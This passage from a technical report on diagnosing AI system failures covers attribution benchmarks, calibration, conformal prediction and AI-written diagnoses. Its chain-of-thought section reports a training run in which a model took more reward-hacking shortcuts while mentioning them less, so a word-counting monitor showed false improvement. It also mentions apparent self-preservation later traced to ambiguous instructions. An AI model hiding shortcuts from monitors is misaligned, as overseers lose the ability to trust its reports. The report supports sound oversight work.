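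Replays need to be repeated because a single refund after correcting the order number could be luck. If 18 of 20 runs with the corrected number lead to a refund, but only one of 20 with the wrong number does, the operator has good evidence that the wrong number contributed to the failure.

### Finding the agent and the step that caused a failure

Reading a long trace to find the error that made a run fail takes time, so researchers have tried to automate the search. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) defines the task as naming the decisive error step and the agent that carried it out. A step is a decisive error if the run failed but would have succeeded had the agent acted correctly at that step. If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts.

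In the refund example, the failure began with the lookup agent at step 2 and only became visible with the refusal at step 5. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes this distinction in its definition.

In TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues instead look for the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. If the checker's job includes comparing order numbers, the system could still have recovered after step 2, so the responsible step is the checker's approval at step 4. Both answers are useful, because the company could repair the lookup, the check or both. *ASCon* (2026) avoids the choice by letting an answer include several agents and steps, together with the type of failure. During an incident, the full list may help an operator more than a single agent and step, but it is harder to score.

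Zhang and colleagues' Who&When benchmark contains 184 failures from 127 agent systems. The systems had tried to answer practical questions, for example by searching the web. Three experts labelled the failures by reading the logs, which took them about 84 hours in total, or nearly half an hour per failure. The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels and settled these cases by discussion.

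The researchers then asked language models to find the decisive error in three ways. The model read the whole log at once, judged one step at a time, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that contained the mistake. Results have improved considerably since that first test in May 2025:

| Test | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best results in 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When short logs, best results in October 2026 | 66.7% | 52.4% |
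| Who&When long logs, best results in October 2026 | 82.1% | 39.3% |
| TraceElephant, April 2026, complete traces and replay | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The October figures come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Short logs averaged nine steps and long ones 29. Claude Opus 5 was best at identifying the agent responsible for a failure in logs of both lengths. GPT-5.6 Terra was best at finding the step responsible in short logs, and Claude Opus 4.8 was best in long ones.

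These percentages come from only 63 short and 28 long logs, about half of the benchmark. The best step result on long logs is 11 correct answers out of 28, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 58%. Opus 5 got ten right and GPT-5.6 Sol got seven, and these differences are too small to rank the models with much confidence. But the best 2025 result on long logs was below 9%, and chance is unlikely to explain an improvement of that size.

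Some of the remaining errors are probably due to the benchmark. Who&When logs contain only outputs, so a model often has to infer what an agent received. The labels are also uncertain. When experts first labelled TraceElephant independently, their agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

For the TraceElephant results in the table, the tool was also given the correct answer to the task. Without it, accuracy falls to 60.6% for the agent and 27.6% for the step. Working without the answer is closer to an operator's situation in many silent failures. Replay raised step accuracy by only three percentage points when the tool had the answer. One likely reason is that the tool replayed only the steps it had picked out from the trace, so it could reject a wrong candidate but had little chance of finding a step it had missed.

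Asking a model which step caused a failure may not be the best way to find it. Zheng and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier whose input is the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a log. With the small model Qwen 7B, the probe found the responsible step in 47.6% of short logs, compared with 14.3% for the best of three prompts. They conclude that models contain much more relevant information than appears in their answers. However, the comparison favours the probe because only the probe was trained on labelled failures. The probe also requires access to the model's internals, which hosted services rarely provide.

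*StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) also replaces the language model's judgement with a small specialised method. It found the step where the mistake happened more accurately than the language-model methods it was compared with, and took 79% less time than the fastest of them. It uses a step's position in the log as one of its clues, so it may do less well on systems whose mistakes tend to happen at other points.

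An operator can use any of these tools to decide where to start reading. On long logs, even the best model in the October test missed the labelled step about six times in ten, so an operator who changed an agent's instructions based only on the model's answer would often change the wrong instructions.

### Whether a model's written reasoning is evidence

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. If the lookup agent had written "the customer means order A137", an operator could find the mistake quickly. But this text is also a model output, and it may not match the calculation that produced the action.

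In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe the Google DeepMind safety team's view that the value of a model's written reasoning depends on how hard the task is. On easy tasks, a model can reach the answer without writing anything down, and the reasoning it does write is often unfaithful. On hard tasks, the model needs the written steps to reach the answer, so they should contain relevant information. The Claude Code bug that discarded earlier reasoning fits this account, since users found the agent forgetful once the reasoning was gone. But copying an order number is an easy task, so the reasoning might contain no sign of the swapped digits.

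Training can also make the reasoning less informative. In October 2026, Google estimated what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning, by analysing an existing training run. Over the course of that run, the model increasingly took shortcuts without mentioning them. A shortcut here is a way to get a high score without doing the task as intended, such as writing code that only recognises the test cases. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the detailed results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

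| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

A monitor that counted suspicious words in the reasoning would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

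Even at the start of the run, the model failed to mention about one in nine of the shortcuts it took. An operator can therefore treat an admission in the reasoning as a lead, but the absence of one does not rule out a shortcut. The actions recorded in the trace are better evidence of what the agent did.

Operators also need to test explanations of suspicious behaviour before accepting them. Shah and Farquhar mention a model that seemed to be trying to preserve itself, but the team investigating it found that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour. An operator who suspects an instruction is the cause can rewrite it, repeat the run many times and see whether the behaviour disappears.

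### Diagnoses written by AI models

An AI model can also investigate an incident by searching logs and measurements and writing a report on the probable cause. Some systems then carry out a fix, but a wrong report can do harm even when a person makes every decision.

*JustDiag!* (Bi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared four such systems on 66 real incidents from a very large data centre. The incidents were faults in computers, storage and networks, not in AI models. A reliability engineer had written an account of each incident. GPT-5.4 gave an outcome score for how well a diagnosis matched this account and a process score for how well the system documented its evidence, alternatives and uncertainty.

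| System | Outcome score | Process score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| JustDiag | 57.7 | 50.5 | 457 seconds |
| The same system without its justification method | 51.0 | 44.0 | 316 seconds |
| RCAgent | 44.3 | 9.5 | 64 seconds |
| Flow-of-Action | 42.8 | 9.3 | 276 seconds |

A judge assigned the outcome score, so 57.7 does not mean that JustDiag found the cause in 57.7% of incidents. The systems ran on Gemini 3 Flash, a small and fast model, and stronger models may do better. The older agents scored low on process partly because neither was built to produce the kind of record the judge marked.

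JustDiag builds this record in stages:

1. It lists possible causes and breaks each one into claims that the data could support or contradict.
2. Specialist agents collect evidence and note where each item came from.
3. For each claim, an agent reports whether the evidence supports it, contradicts it or is insufficient.
4. A coordinating agent ranks the causes by total support minus total contradiction.
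5. The system labels the case as resolved, provisionally resolved, in need of more evidence, or stalled.

The system ranks causes by the total support for their claims, not by probability, so a cause that it has divided into five claims can outrank an equally good one with three. If the case stalls, the report still includes the leading cause, the remaining alternatives, the conflicting evidence and the next check to make.

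In one incident, a surge of connections coincided with heavy load and storage problems. The version without the justification method marked the case as resolved and listed the disks as the cause. JustDiag ranked an application overloaded by the connections as the leading explanation, kept two alternatives open and labelled the case stalled because one check was missing. The first report might have led an operator to start replacing disks, while JustDiag's report identified a check that could distinguish between the possible causes.

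But JustDiag marked 61 of the 66 cases as resolved and only three as stalled. Three cases are too few to show that it stops at the right times, and an average outcome score of 57.7 suggests that some of the 61 deserved more doubt. In a smaller test on ten incidents, removing the links to evidence reduced the process score from 53.8 to 35.4 but the outcome score only from 53.6 to 49.1. A system can thus write a fairly convincing diagnosis without documented evidence. Removing the competition between causes slightly raised the outcome score, to 55.8, so any benefit from alternative causes may depend on how operators use them. The study did not test this, because only an AI judge read the diagnoses.

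*Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues, 2026) asked employees of Westermo, a maker of network equipment, to assess failure diagnoses written by a language model. Westermo tests its devices every night, and its engineers search the logs by hand when a test fails. The researchers built two systems on GPT-5.4 to write the diagnoses, one with a single agent and one with several. Six employees rated the systems' reports on two real failures and then discussed them for about 80 minutes.

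The two systems showed no consistent difference in quality. The single agent took about 40 seconds and cost about $0.07 per report, while the group of agents took about 130 seconds and cost roughly twice as much. Over 30 repeated runs of each failure, the single agent also reached the same conclusion more often, although a consistent conclusion can still be wrong.

Participants repeatedly said that the evidence section, which listed relevant log entries, was one of the most valuable parts of the report. It gave them a place to start even when they rejected the stated cause. They found the reports least useful for simple or familiar failures and expected them to help more with unusual problems or for newcomers. The study did not independently confirm the causes or time the manual work, so it can't show that the reports were correct or saved time. It also included only six people at one company,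 but their preference is informative because they knew the kind of work the reports were meant to support.

The same engineers worried that a plausible but wrong diagnosis could narrow their search. One said that if the agent calls something normal, "you might not even think about looking there". They expected the suggestion to keep influencing them even after they had set the report aside. A fluent but wrong report could therefore be worse than no report for an operator under time pressure.

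When a report cites its evidence, an engineer can open the log, confirm that the entry exists and decide whether it supports the conclusion. This works well against invented or misread evidence but less well against omissions, because an engineer who checks five genuine log entries learns nothing about a sixth that the agent ignored. JustDiag's list of alternatives and missing checks addresses this weakness, but only for causes that the system includes.

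Shah and Farquhar report results from a related task, checking facts in AI outputs. Evidence gathered by an AI helped people a lot, but adding the AI's reasoning and confidence could make them trust it too much and reduce their accuracy. This agrees with the Westermo engineers' preference for evidence over the stated cause, and is a reason to test JustDiag's fuller reports with operators before assuming that more explanation is better.

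Checking also has to be quick enough to do during an incident. Some of the Westermo reports contained wrong timestamps, which made the cited entries hard to find, and participants asked for links that open the right place in the log. They also wanted a low or medium confidence rating to appear near the top of the report. But the engineers found these ratings difficult to interpret, and the researchers had not compared them with how often the diagnoses were right.

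## Uncertainty: what it measures and how operators use it

A rating like the "medium" confidence that puzzled Westermo's engineers is of little use unless the reader knows what it measures. An incident dashboard can display three different uncertainties in figures that look alike. Suppose a company uses a model to sort customers' messages into refunds, deliveries and complaints, and an operator sees these three lines:

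| On the dashboard | Question it bears on | What would reduce the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| "Refund, 95%" beside a message | Is this output right? | Someone reads the message |
| "Correctly sorted: 85%, down from 92%" | Has the service really got worse? | More graded messages |
| "Probable cause: new configuration, high confidence" | Is this diagnosis right? | A test, such as restoring the old configuration for some of the traffic |

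A model's confidence in its outputs can differ widely from an operator's confidence about the incident. In a silent failure, the model may assign 95% confidence to outputs that are mostly wrong, while the operator is almost sure that accuracy has fallen but does not know why. The 95% does not show that the service is healthy, nor is it the probability that a new configuration caused the drop.

### Calibration

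A model that sorts things into categories usually gives each category a score between 0 and 1, and many dashboards display the highest score as the model's confidence. The scores are calibrated if they match how often the model is right, so that 80% of the outputs with a confidence of 80% are correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *PACE-LM*, define it by sorting outputs into bins of similar confidence:

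ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here n is the number of outputs, nₘ is the number in bin m, and the other two terms are the share of correct outputs and the average confidence in that bin. For 100 messages, the figures might look like this:

| Average confidence | Messages | Correct on a normal day | Correct during an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 45 (90%) | 30 (60%) |
| 80% | 30 | 21 (70%) | 15 (50%) |
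| 60% | 20 | 12 (60%) | 10 (50%) |
| All: 83.5% | 100 | 78 | 55 |

On the normal day, the ECE is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0, or 0.055. During the incident it is 0.285. The average confidence is 83.5% both times, so a chart of the model's confidence would stay flat while the number of correct answers fell from 78 to 55. The ECE shows the problem, but calculating it requires finding out which answers were correct.

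A low ECE doesn't make a score useful. If the model gave every message on the normal day a score of 78%, its ECE would be zero, but the scores would not help anyone choose which messages to check.

Correcting the scores of a model that is working normally is fairly easy. A developer takes outputs with known outcomes and fits a curve that converts each raw score to the observed frequency. Platt scaling uses an S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression uses a series of steps that never go down. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) applied isotonic regression to a model that forecasts rain in Australia. The ECE fell from 0.089 to 0.008, and accuracy stayed at about 80%. But the wrong curve can make calibration worse. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) found that Platt scaling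 raised the ECE of one chronic kidney disease model from 0.031 to 0.307.

### Ensembles and conformal prediction

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task, and the spread of their answers is a measure of uncertainty. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) uses one in a system that warns of leaks while a ship takes on hydrogen fuel. Seven neural networks, each trained from a different random start, use the first ten seconds of sensor readings to estimate how fast the gas is escaping. The system takes their average as its estimate and treats a wide spread as a warning that the estimate may be unreliable. This is a rule of thumb without any guarantee, and the networks can agree on a wrong answer because they all learned from the same experiments.

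Conformal prediction does come with a guarantee. It returns a set of possible labels, and the set contains the correct one at least as often as the user asks, for example 90% of the time. The common "split" version works as follows:

1. Set aside some examples with known labels that the model did not see in training. These are the calibration data.
2. For each one, subtract the model's score for the correct label from 1. A high result means that the correct label came as a surprise.
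3. Find the value that about 90% of these results do not exceed. With 99 examples, it is the 90th smallest.
4. For a new input, include every label whose result would be no higher than that value.

If the value is 0.70, the set includes every label with a score of at least 0.30. A message with scores of 0.55 for refund, 0.35 for complaint and 0.10 for delivery gets the set "refund or complaint". A message with 0.95 for refund gets only "refund".

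The coverage guarantee holds even for a poor model, which produces larger prediction sets. But it is an average over all inputs. If 95% of the traffic has 95% coverage and the other 5% has none, total coverage is still just above 90%.

The guarantee also requires the calibration data and the new data to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the combined data is equally likely. In practice, the new data must resemble the calibration data. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows that a change in the mix of labels is enough to break the guarantee, even if the images come from the same source.

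### What an incident does to the guarantee

An incident often begins because new data have stopped resembling the old. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, measured how such a change affected coverage on eight prediction tasks from a set of supply-chain records. The models learned from data up to February 2020, the conformal method used data from the next six months, and the test covered the later part of the COVID-19 pandemic. The target coverage was 90%. Coverage fell by 0.1 percentage points for the task of predicting the sales office and by 77.1 points for payment terms.

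Standard tests detected distribution shift in all eight tasks, but the strength of the signal had almost no relation to the loss of coverage (correlation at most 0.19). An operator who sees the alert "distribution shift detected" therefore can't tell whether the confidence figures are still usable. In the worst tasks, the models also appeared more certain, because their scores became more concentrated on a single label.

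Lee found that a model's reliance on its most important feature, measured with SHAP values, was a better warning sign. In the three tasks that lost more than 70 points, one feature accounted for 47% to 54% of the total importance. Two other tasks were also above Lee's proposed limit of 40% but lost only 0.1 and 18.5 points. The measure worked much worse for neural networks than for the boosted decision trees in the main test. A team could use it before a release to list which models to monitor more closely.

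Eniolade's kidney models failed in a way that looks even more like a software incident. Eniolade trained five models on the records of 400 patients at a hospital in India, then ran them on 97 patients in Boston. The conformal sets contained the correct diagnosis 80% to 98% of the time for Indian test patients, but only 21% to 25% of the time in Boston. Seven of the 24 inputs did not exist in the Boston records, so Eniolade filled them with typical Indian values, and the disease was also much rarer there. The comparison is too small and artificial to show how such models would do in another hospital, but it is a good imitation of what happens when a data pipeline breaks and fills blank fields with default values.

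Set size was an unreliable warning. One of the five models, a logistic regression, gave every Boston patient exactly one diagnosis, which normally signals low uncertainty, but it was right for only 23.7% of them. The same share of patients had the disease, so the model may have labelled everyone as ill. Another model returned an empty set for more than half of the patients, which an operator could have treated as an alarm.

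### What each remedy needs

Recalibration can restore the guarantee if someone collects a new, representative set of examples with correct labels, as *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions* recommends for each new setting. A few people could label a hundred messages for the message-sorting model within an hour or two, but labels for a lender's model might take years. The new calibration is also valid only while the data stay the same, and during an incident the next attempted fix may change them again.

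Other methods try to correct for the shift. Correia and Louizos (2025) write in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* that most of these methods require knowing the type of shift in advance, for example that only the mix of inputs will change. Their own method uses new data without labels to estimate how much coverage has dropped. Methods that use only unlabelled data cannot detect every fault. When Lundberg and colleagues swapped the labels of two operating rooms, the relation between room and duration changed, but unlabelled records would have looked the same as before if the two rooms had been equally busy with similar patients.

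Adaptive conformal inference makes the sets larger after the correct label falls outside them and smaller when coverage is too high. It needs no assumption about the shift, but it requires the correct label soon after each prediction. In Lee's tests, it restored overall coverage under severe shift, but the sets became much less informative. In the extreme case, every message would get the set "refund, delivery or complaint", which always contains the correct label but doesn't help sort the messages.

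Operators can also use abstention, where the system passes uncertain cases to a person. This works only if the confidence scores still separate right answers from wrong ones. In the earlier example, a rule that sends staff every message with confidence below 90% would leave the 50 highest-confidence messages unreviewed. Five of those were wrong on the normal day and 20 during the incident. Abstention also needs enough staff, because if a fault makes the system uncertain about 40% of 10,000 daily messages, staff have 4,000 to read each day.

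Flehmig and colleagues add checks that do not depend on the model's score. An "input guard" looks for missing values, wrong formats and sensors stuck at one reading, and a separate monitor flags inputs unlike the training data. In Boston, a simple check for missing fields would have caught the seven absent inputs before anyone looked at a confidence figure.

### Whether a change in a metric is real

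The operator's uncertainty about a metric comes mostly from sampling. Suppose staff grade 200 sorted messages in each of two hours, and the number of correct ones falls from 184 to 170. An approximate 95% interval for a rate p based on n graded messages is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

This gives 88.2% to 95.8% for the earlier hour and 80.1% to 89.9% for the later one. An interval for the difference is a better way to judge the drop. The difference is 7 points, give or take 6.2, so the interval runs from 0.8 to 13.2. Because it excludes zero, there is fair evidence of a real fall, though its size could be anything from trivial to serious. An operator who saw only that the two hourly intervals overlap might conclude that the drop could be noise. The interval for the difference also assumes that the graded messages are a random sample of the traffic, so it doesn't account for any bias in how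 staff picked them.

A monitor that makes this comparison every hour will often raise false alarms. When nothing is wrong, each interval has a 5% chance of excluding zero, so over 24 independent checks the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%. Dividing the 5% by 24 keeps the daily risk of a false alarm below 5%, but it raises the 1.96 in the formula to about 3.08. The interval for the same 7-point fall then runs from −2.8 to 16.8, which includes zero, so the monitor raises no alarm. The operator therefore gets fewer false alarms but finds real faults later.

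Anytime-valid tests suit a monitor that runs without a fixed end. They limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the operator looks. For example, suppose a service should have at most 10% errors. A simple monitor keeps a score that starts at 1 and raises an alarm if the score reaches 20. Each wrong answer doubles the score, and each right answer multiplies it by 8/9. At an error rate of exactly 10%, the average factor is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, so the score does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

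If the error rate rises to 20%, this alarm goes off after about 70 graded answers on average. At 15% it takes roughly 800, because the factors in this example are better suited to detecting a larger fault. A team has to decide which size of fault it most wants to catch quickly.

*The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) lists versions of these tests for streams with few true labels and one for streams with none, which uses a second model to estimate errors. The paper's main subject is models that keep adapting to new data while they run. If the monitor uses the same scores as the adaptation, those scores depend on one another, and the limit on false alarms may no longer hold.

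### Confidence in a diagnosis

A proposed cause is free text, so a tool can't read its probability off a list of category scores. Zhang and colleagues built a separate estimator for causes that language models proposed for cloud incidents. GPT-4, the best model they tried, was right in 43.4% of cases, so it was important to know when its answers could be trusted.

The estimator retrieves similar past incidents and asks GPT-4 whether they contain enough evidence to judge the new one. It then asks for a rating of the proposed cause. It repeats both questions, averages the answers and converts the two averages into a probability, using 2,000 incidents with known causes. On 3,000 further incidents, each part of the method helped:

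| Basis of the confidence score | ECE |
|---|---|
| Rating of the cause only | 0.261 |
| Rating only, fitted to past incidents | 0.157 |
| Rating and evidence question, not fitted | 0.118 |
| Rating and evidence question, fitted | 0.082 |

GPT-4 also judged whether each proposed cause matched the real one, so most of these figures depend on its judgement. People checked only the causes with a confidence of 80% to 100% and found 86% of them clearly or very similar to the real cause, which fits the stated confidence. Models have improved greatly since 2023, but a team that wants such a probability today still needs a large collection of resolved incidents. That collection will contain few incidents similar to one of a new type, and when GPT-4 reported little evidence, it tended to overrate wrong causes and underrate correct ones.

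*ARGUS* (Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner, 2026) is an assistant for diagnosing faults in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on many servers. A prototype used the language model's ratings of its own confidence, but these varied between runs on the same fault, so the team replaced them with a fixed rule based on the evidence. A diagnosis gets the label "Very High" if all the assistant's data requests succeed and at least two other sources, such as a runbook and a similar past incident, contribute. Failed requests or fewer sources lower the label.

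In a test with ten deliberate faults, this rule gives "Very High" to seven diagnoses and "High" to three. The raters judged all three "High" diagnoses fully correct, but two of the seven "Very High" ones only partly correct. Ten faults are too few to establish a pattern, but they illustrate that an assistant can collect all the data it asks for, which is what the label measures, and still draw the wrong conclusion.

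The label also doesn't reflect evidence that the assistant cannot request. In a real incident at the company where researchers tested ARGUS, the assistant correctly reported that a software image was missing. An automatic clean-up rule at the cloud provider had deleted it, but the assistant had no access to the provider's settings, and nothing in its report showed that it lacked this access.

Senja and colleagues interviewed six engineers at the company. Two found the label useful, while three ignored it under stress or thought it harmful. One feared that high confidence early on would "guide the team into the wrong direction". Several proposed that gaps in the evidence be allowed to lower the label, but that nothing should raise it above what the evidence supports. The same caution applies to JustDiag, which marked 61 of its 66 cases as resolved.

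### Percentages, ranges, frequencies, words and flags

A dashboard can present the same uncertainty in several formats, each with a typical weakness:

| Format | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "80% likely that the new version is at fault" | Looks precise, whether or not anyone has checked its calibration |
| Range | "Correctly sorted: 80–90%" | Takes practice to read |
| Frequency | "The new version was at fault in 8 of 10 similar incidents" | Needs a record of similar incidents |
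| Words | "Probably the new version" | Readers attach different probabilities to the same word |
| Flag | "Estimate unreliable" | Hides the degree of uncertainty |

People misperceive stated percentages. Nizri and colleagues use a formula from prospect theory, a psychological account of decisions under risk, in which people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. With the parameter value they use for Americans, a stated 90% feels like about 79%, and a stated 10% like about 17%. They propose displaying a distorted figure that people will perceive as the right one. This could cause trouble on an operator's dashboard, because an engineer who compared the displayed figures with actual outcomes would find them miscalibrated.

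Uncertainty ranges caused the most trouble in a study by Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*. Sixteen hospital staff, 12 of them ward managers or their assistants, used forecasts of how many nurses a ward would need and how many would be absent. Each person used three versions: a forecast line, the line with a shaded 95% band, and both with a view of past forecasts. The order of the first two varied, but the version with past forecasts always came last.

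| | Line only | Line and band | Line, band and past forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding days that need action (F1 score) | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Finding the least uncertain days for care demand (F1 score) | Not asked | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Finding the most uncertain days for absences (F1 score) | Not asked | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Confidence in own decisions (1 to 7) | 5.00 | 3.94 | 4.44 |

Even with an explanatory note on the screen, many participants looked for the highest or lowest point of the band when they should have looked at its width. Confidence fell from 5.00 to 3.94, a statistically significant drop. Lower confidence can be appropriate when a forecast is uncertain, but these participants mostly could not tell which days were uncertain, and they found the days that needed action equally well without the band. The researchers drew the bands by hand to suit the tasks, so the study tests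 how people read a band, not how good a model's bands are.

One participant asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty?" Another would plan extra staff for days on which absences were hard to predict. Rollwagen and colleagues recommend that the display show a suggested action like this for very uncertain days.

Flehmig and colleagues describe such a response for hydrogen leaks. Their system forecasts how the gas will spread and shows a map of its confidence. When uncertainty is high, operators should trigger a safety measure, such as ventilation or slower refuelling, rather than wait. The rule makes sense there because these measures cost much less than an emergency shutdown, and an independent system still shuts the plant down if they fail. The cautious choice is less obvious with software, where rolling back may, for example, restore an old security flaw.

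On four held-out experiments, the hydrogen system's 95% intervals contained 99.0% of the measurements and its 50% intervals contained 88.3%, so the intervals were too wide. This is safer than intervals that are too narrow, but under the conservative rule it could lead to unnecessary interventions. The map treats the estimated leak rate as exact, although using the estimate instead of the true rate raised the average error in gas concentration from 0.018 to 0.025. The spread among the seven networks is a separate warning that an operator would have to consider alongside the map. The study tested the forecasts on recorded and simulated leaks in a test channel, without operators.

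There is less evidence for the other formats. Rollwagen and colleagues cite a skin-cancer screening trial by Cao and colleagues in which frequencies helped people adjust how much they relied on the AI. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that hedged wording made people less confident and less likely to accept an AI's answers, whether right or wrong, and did not improve people's accuracy.

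As for flags, *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* advises against simple "high risk" and "low risk" labels because they led to hasty decisions. But its experiment with 24 analysts and students deliberately used continuous scales, so it did not test such labels. Each of the four displays in the experiment covered 96 decisions about security alerts:

| | Confidence display | Written rationale | "What if" explanation | Confidence bar with optional rationale |
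|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Average time per alert | 18.4 s | 16.7 s | 21.2 s | 19.1 s |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust score (0 to 100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Changed their first decision | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

Confidence alone produced the fewest correct decisions, and 42% of participants reported that they glanced at it but rarely looked at the details. The confidence bar and rationale together did significantly better than the rationale alone, which suggests that a confidence figure can help people who can weigh it against a rationale. The combined version hid the rationale until the participant asked for it, so the layout may explain some of the gain. The trust score comes from a questionnaire on trust in automation, where a higher score means more trust. The paper's name for it, "trust calibration",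 wrongly suggests that the trust was deserved.

### Do confidence displays improve decisions?

Across several trials, displaying an AI's confidence changed how much people relied on the AI more consistently than it improved their decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes a trial in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones. Their decisions were no better, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. An operator might do better if they know something the model doesn't, such as that a new version was released ten minutes ago.

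Nizri and colleagues tested whether calibration itself affects people's decisions. In their rain experiment, 150 people each saw 20 forecasts from one of five versions of the system and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. Calibration alone did not bring people's decisions closer to the forecasts, but calibration combined with the prospect-theory correction did. A second experiment on loans gave the same result. Reported trust was about the same for all versions. Following a forecast more closely helps only when the forecast is good, and it could make things worse during an incident.

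The same reservation applies to a finding by Vodrahalli and colleagues, summarised by Nizri and colleagues, that people made more accurate decisions when the display exaggerated the AI's confidence. This is plausible where people trust an AI too little. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, although they knew that the AI was right about 76% of the time. They would have done better by always accepting its answer. Adding explanations then raised their confidence but not their accuracy. An exaggerated display would help such people while the model is working normally, but it would mislead them when the model fails.

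In *Engaging with AI* (2025), performance improved significantly when participants saw the AI's confidence, although one wrote, "I wasn't sure if I should trust the confidence level." Explaining the uncertainty may not resolve such doubts. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which about 200 people saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict or no explanation. The three groups did not differ in their confidence or in how much they said they relied on the AI. All groups were more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high.

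People respond to confidence figures, so it is risky to keep showing one after its calibration has failed. A trial closer to an operator's work would have the calibration fail partway through and measure how long people take to notice.

### Two minutes and one reversible action

The usual argument for always showing uncertainty is that a figure on its own looks more reliable than it is. This holds for someone with time to investigate, but an operator in an incident may have two minutes to decide whether to roll back a new version, which they could reinstate later.

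For that decision, uncertainty matters only if it could change what the operator does. Suppose the team has agreed to roll back whenever the chance that the new version is at fault exceeds 30%, a limit that depends on how much harm waiting or an unnecessary rollback would do. If the estimate is 55% to 85%, the whole range is above the limit, so studying the uncertainty wastes time. If the estimate is 10% to 60%, the range crosses the limit, so the operator should use the two minutes for a check that could settle the question, such as comparing errors on the old and new versions. If no such check exists, the operator should follow the conservative rule and roll back, because a rollback is reversible.

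A good first screen for this operator would therefore be short. It could state that the drop is larger than normal variation, that it began with the new version, and that a rollback is available and reversible. It should also flag any missing data that could change the decision. It should leave out the model's confidence in its own outputs, because the incident may have invalidated it. In the ARGUS study, four of the six engineers found the system's reports too dense to read under stress, and participants asked for a one- or two-sentence summary at the top.

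Operators can read more than that in two minutes, since the security analysts needed only about 20 seconds per alert. But a format such as a shaded band takes practice to read, so a team that wants ranges on the first screen should train its operators with them before an incident.

The system should still record the full estimates and keep them one click away. If the errors continue after the rollback, the operator has no quick action left and needs to know at once which other causes remain plausible and which data were missing.

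## Acting before the cause is known

In one of the bank incidents that Li and colleagues describe, operators spent two hours looking for the cause before they tried the rollback that ended the failure. Rolling back immediately would have prevented up to two hours of failed calls, and the operators would still have had the logs to search for the cause.

Containing an incident, as the rollback did, requires an operator to know that harm is occurring, roughly where, and which available action would stop it. Diagnosing it, which was the purpose of the search, also requires establishing why it began. Cases like the bank's support the common advice to contain first and explain later.

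### When "contain first" is good advice

The advice assumes that delay does more harm than a needless action. This is often true for a shopping assistant but may be false for a model that ambulance dispatchers rely on. In *Deployment corrections*, a framework for companies that offer AI models online, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) warn that a shutdown could lead to deaths in some industries. In one of their invented scenarios, a developer limits how many prompts customers can send per hour but exempts selected safety-critical customers, such as emergency services.

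It also assumes the operator can reverse the action. The operator can restart a halted model in minutes, but customers whose products broke in the meantime may have moved to a competitor. An agent halted after issuing a credit but before recording it may issue the credit again when it restarts. O'Brien and colleagues' list of possible responses includes destroying a model and its data, which nobody should do before the cause is clear.

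Containment can destroy evidence too. After Anthropic made a precautionary rollback on Sonnet 4, it could no longer use live traffic to check whether the compiler bug had affected that model. A team can reduce this loss by saving the logs, settings and software versions before it acts. It can also keep one faulty server running on copies of real requests, without sending its answers to anyone.

Finally, the advice assumes that the action works whatever the cause. Some of Cloudflare's engineers suspected an attack during the November 2025 outage, but the cause was an oversized configuration file, which blocking hostile traffic would not have repaired. In another scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, attackers learn to get past a model's filters. The developer considers limiting the model to trusted customers, which would have worked against careless users, but rejects the idea because skilled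 attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

### The available actions

| Action | What it requires | What it can break |
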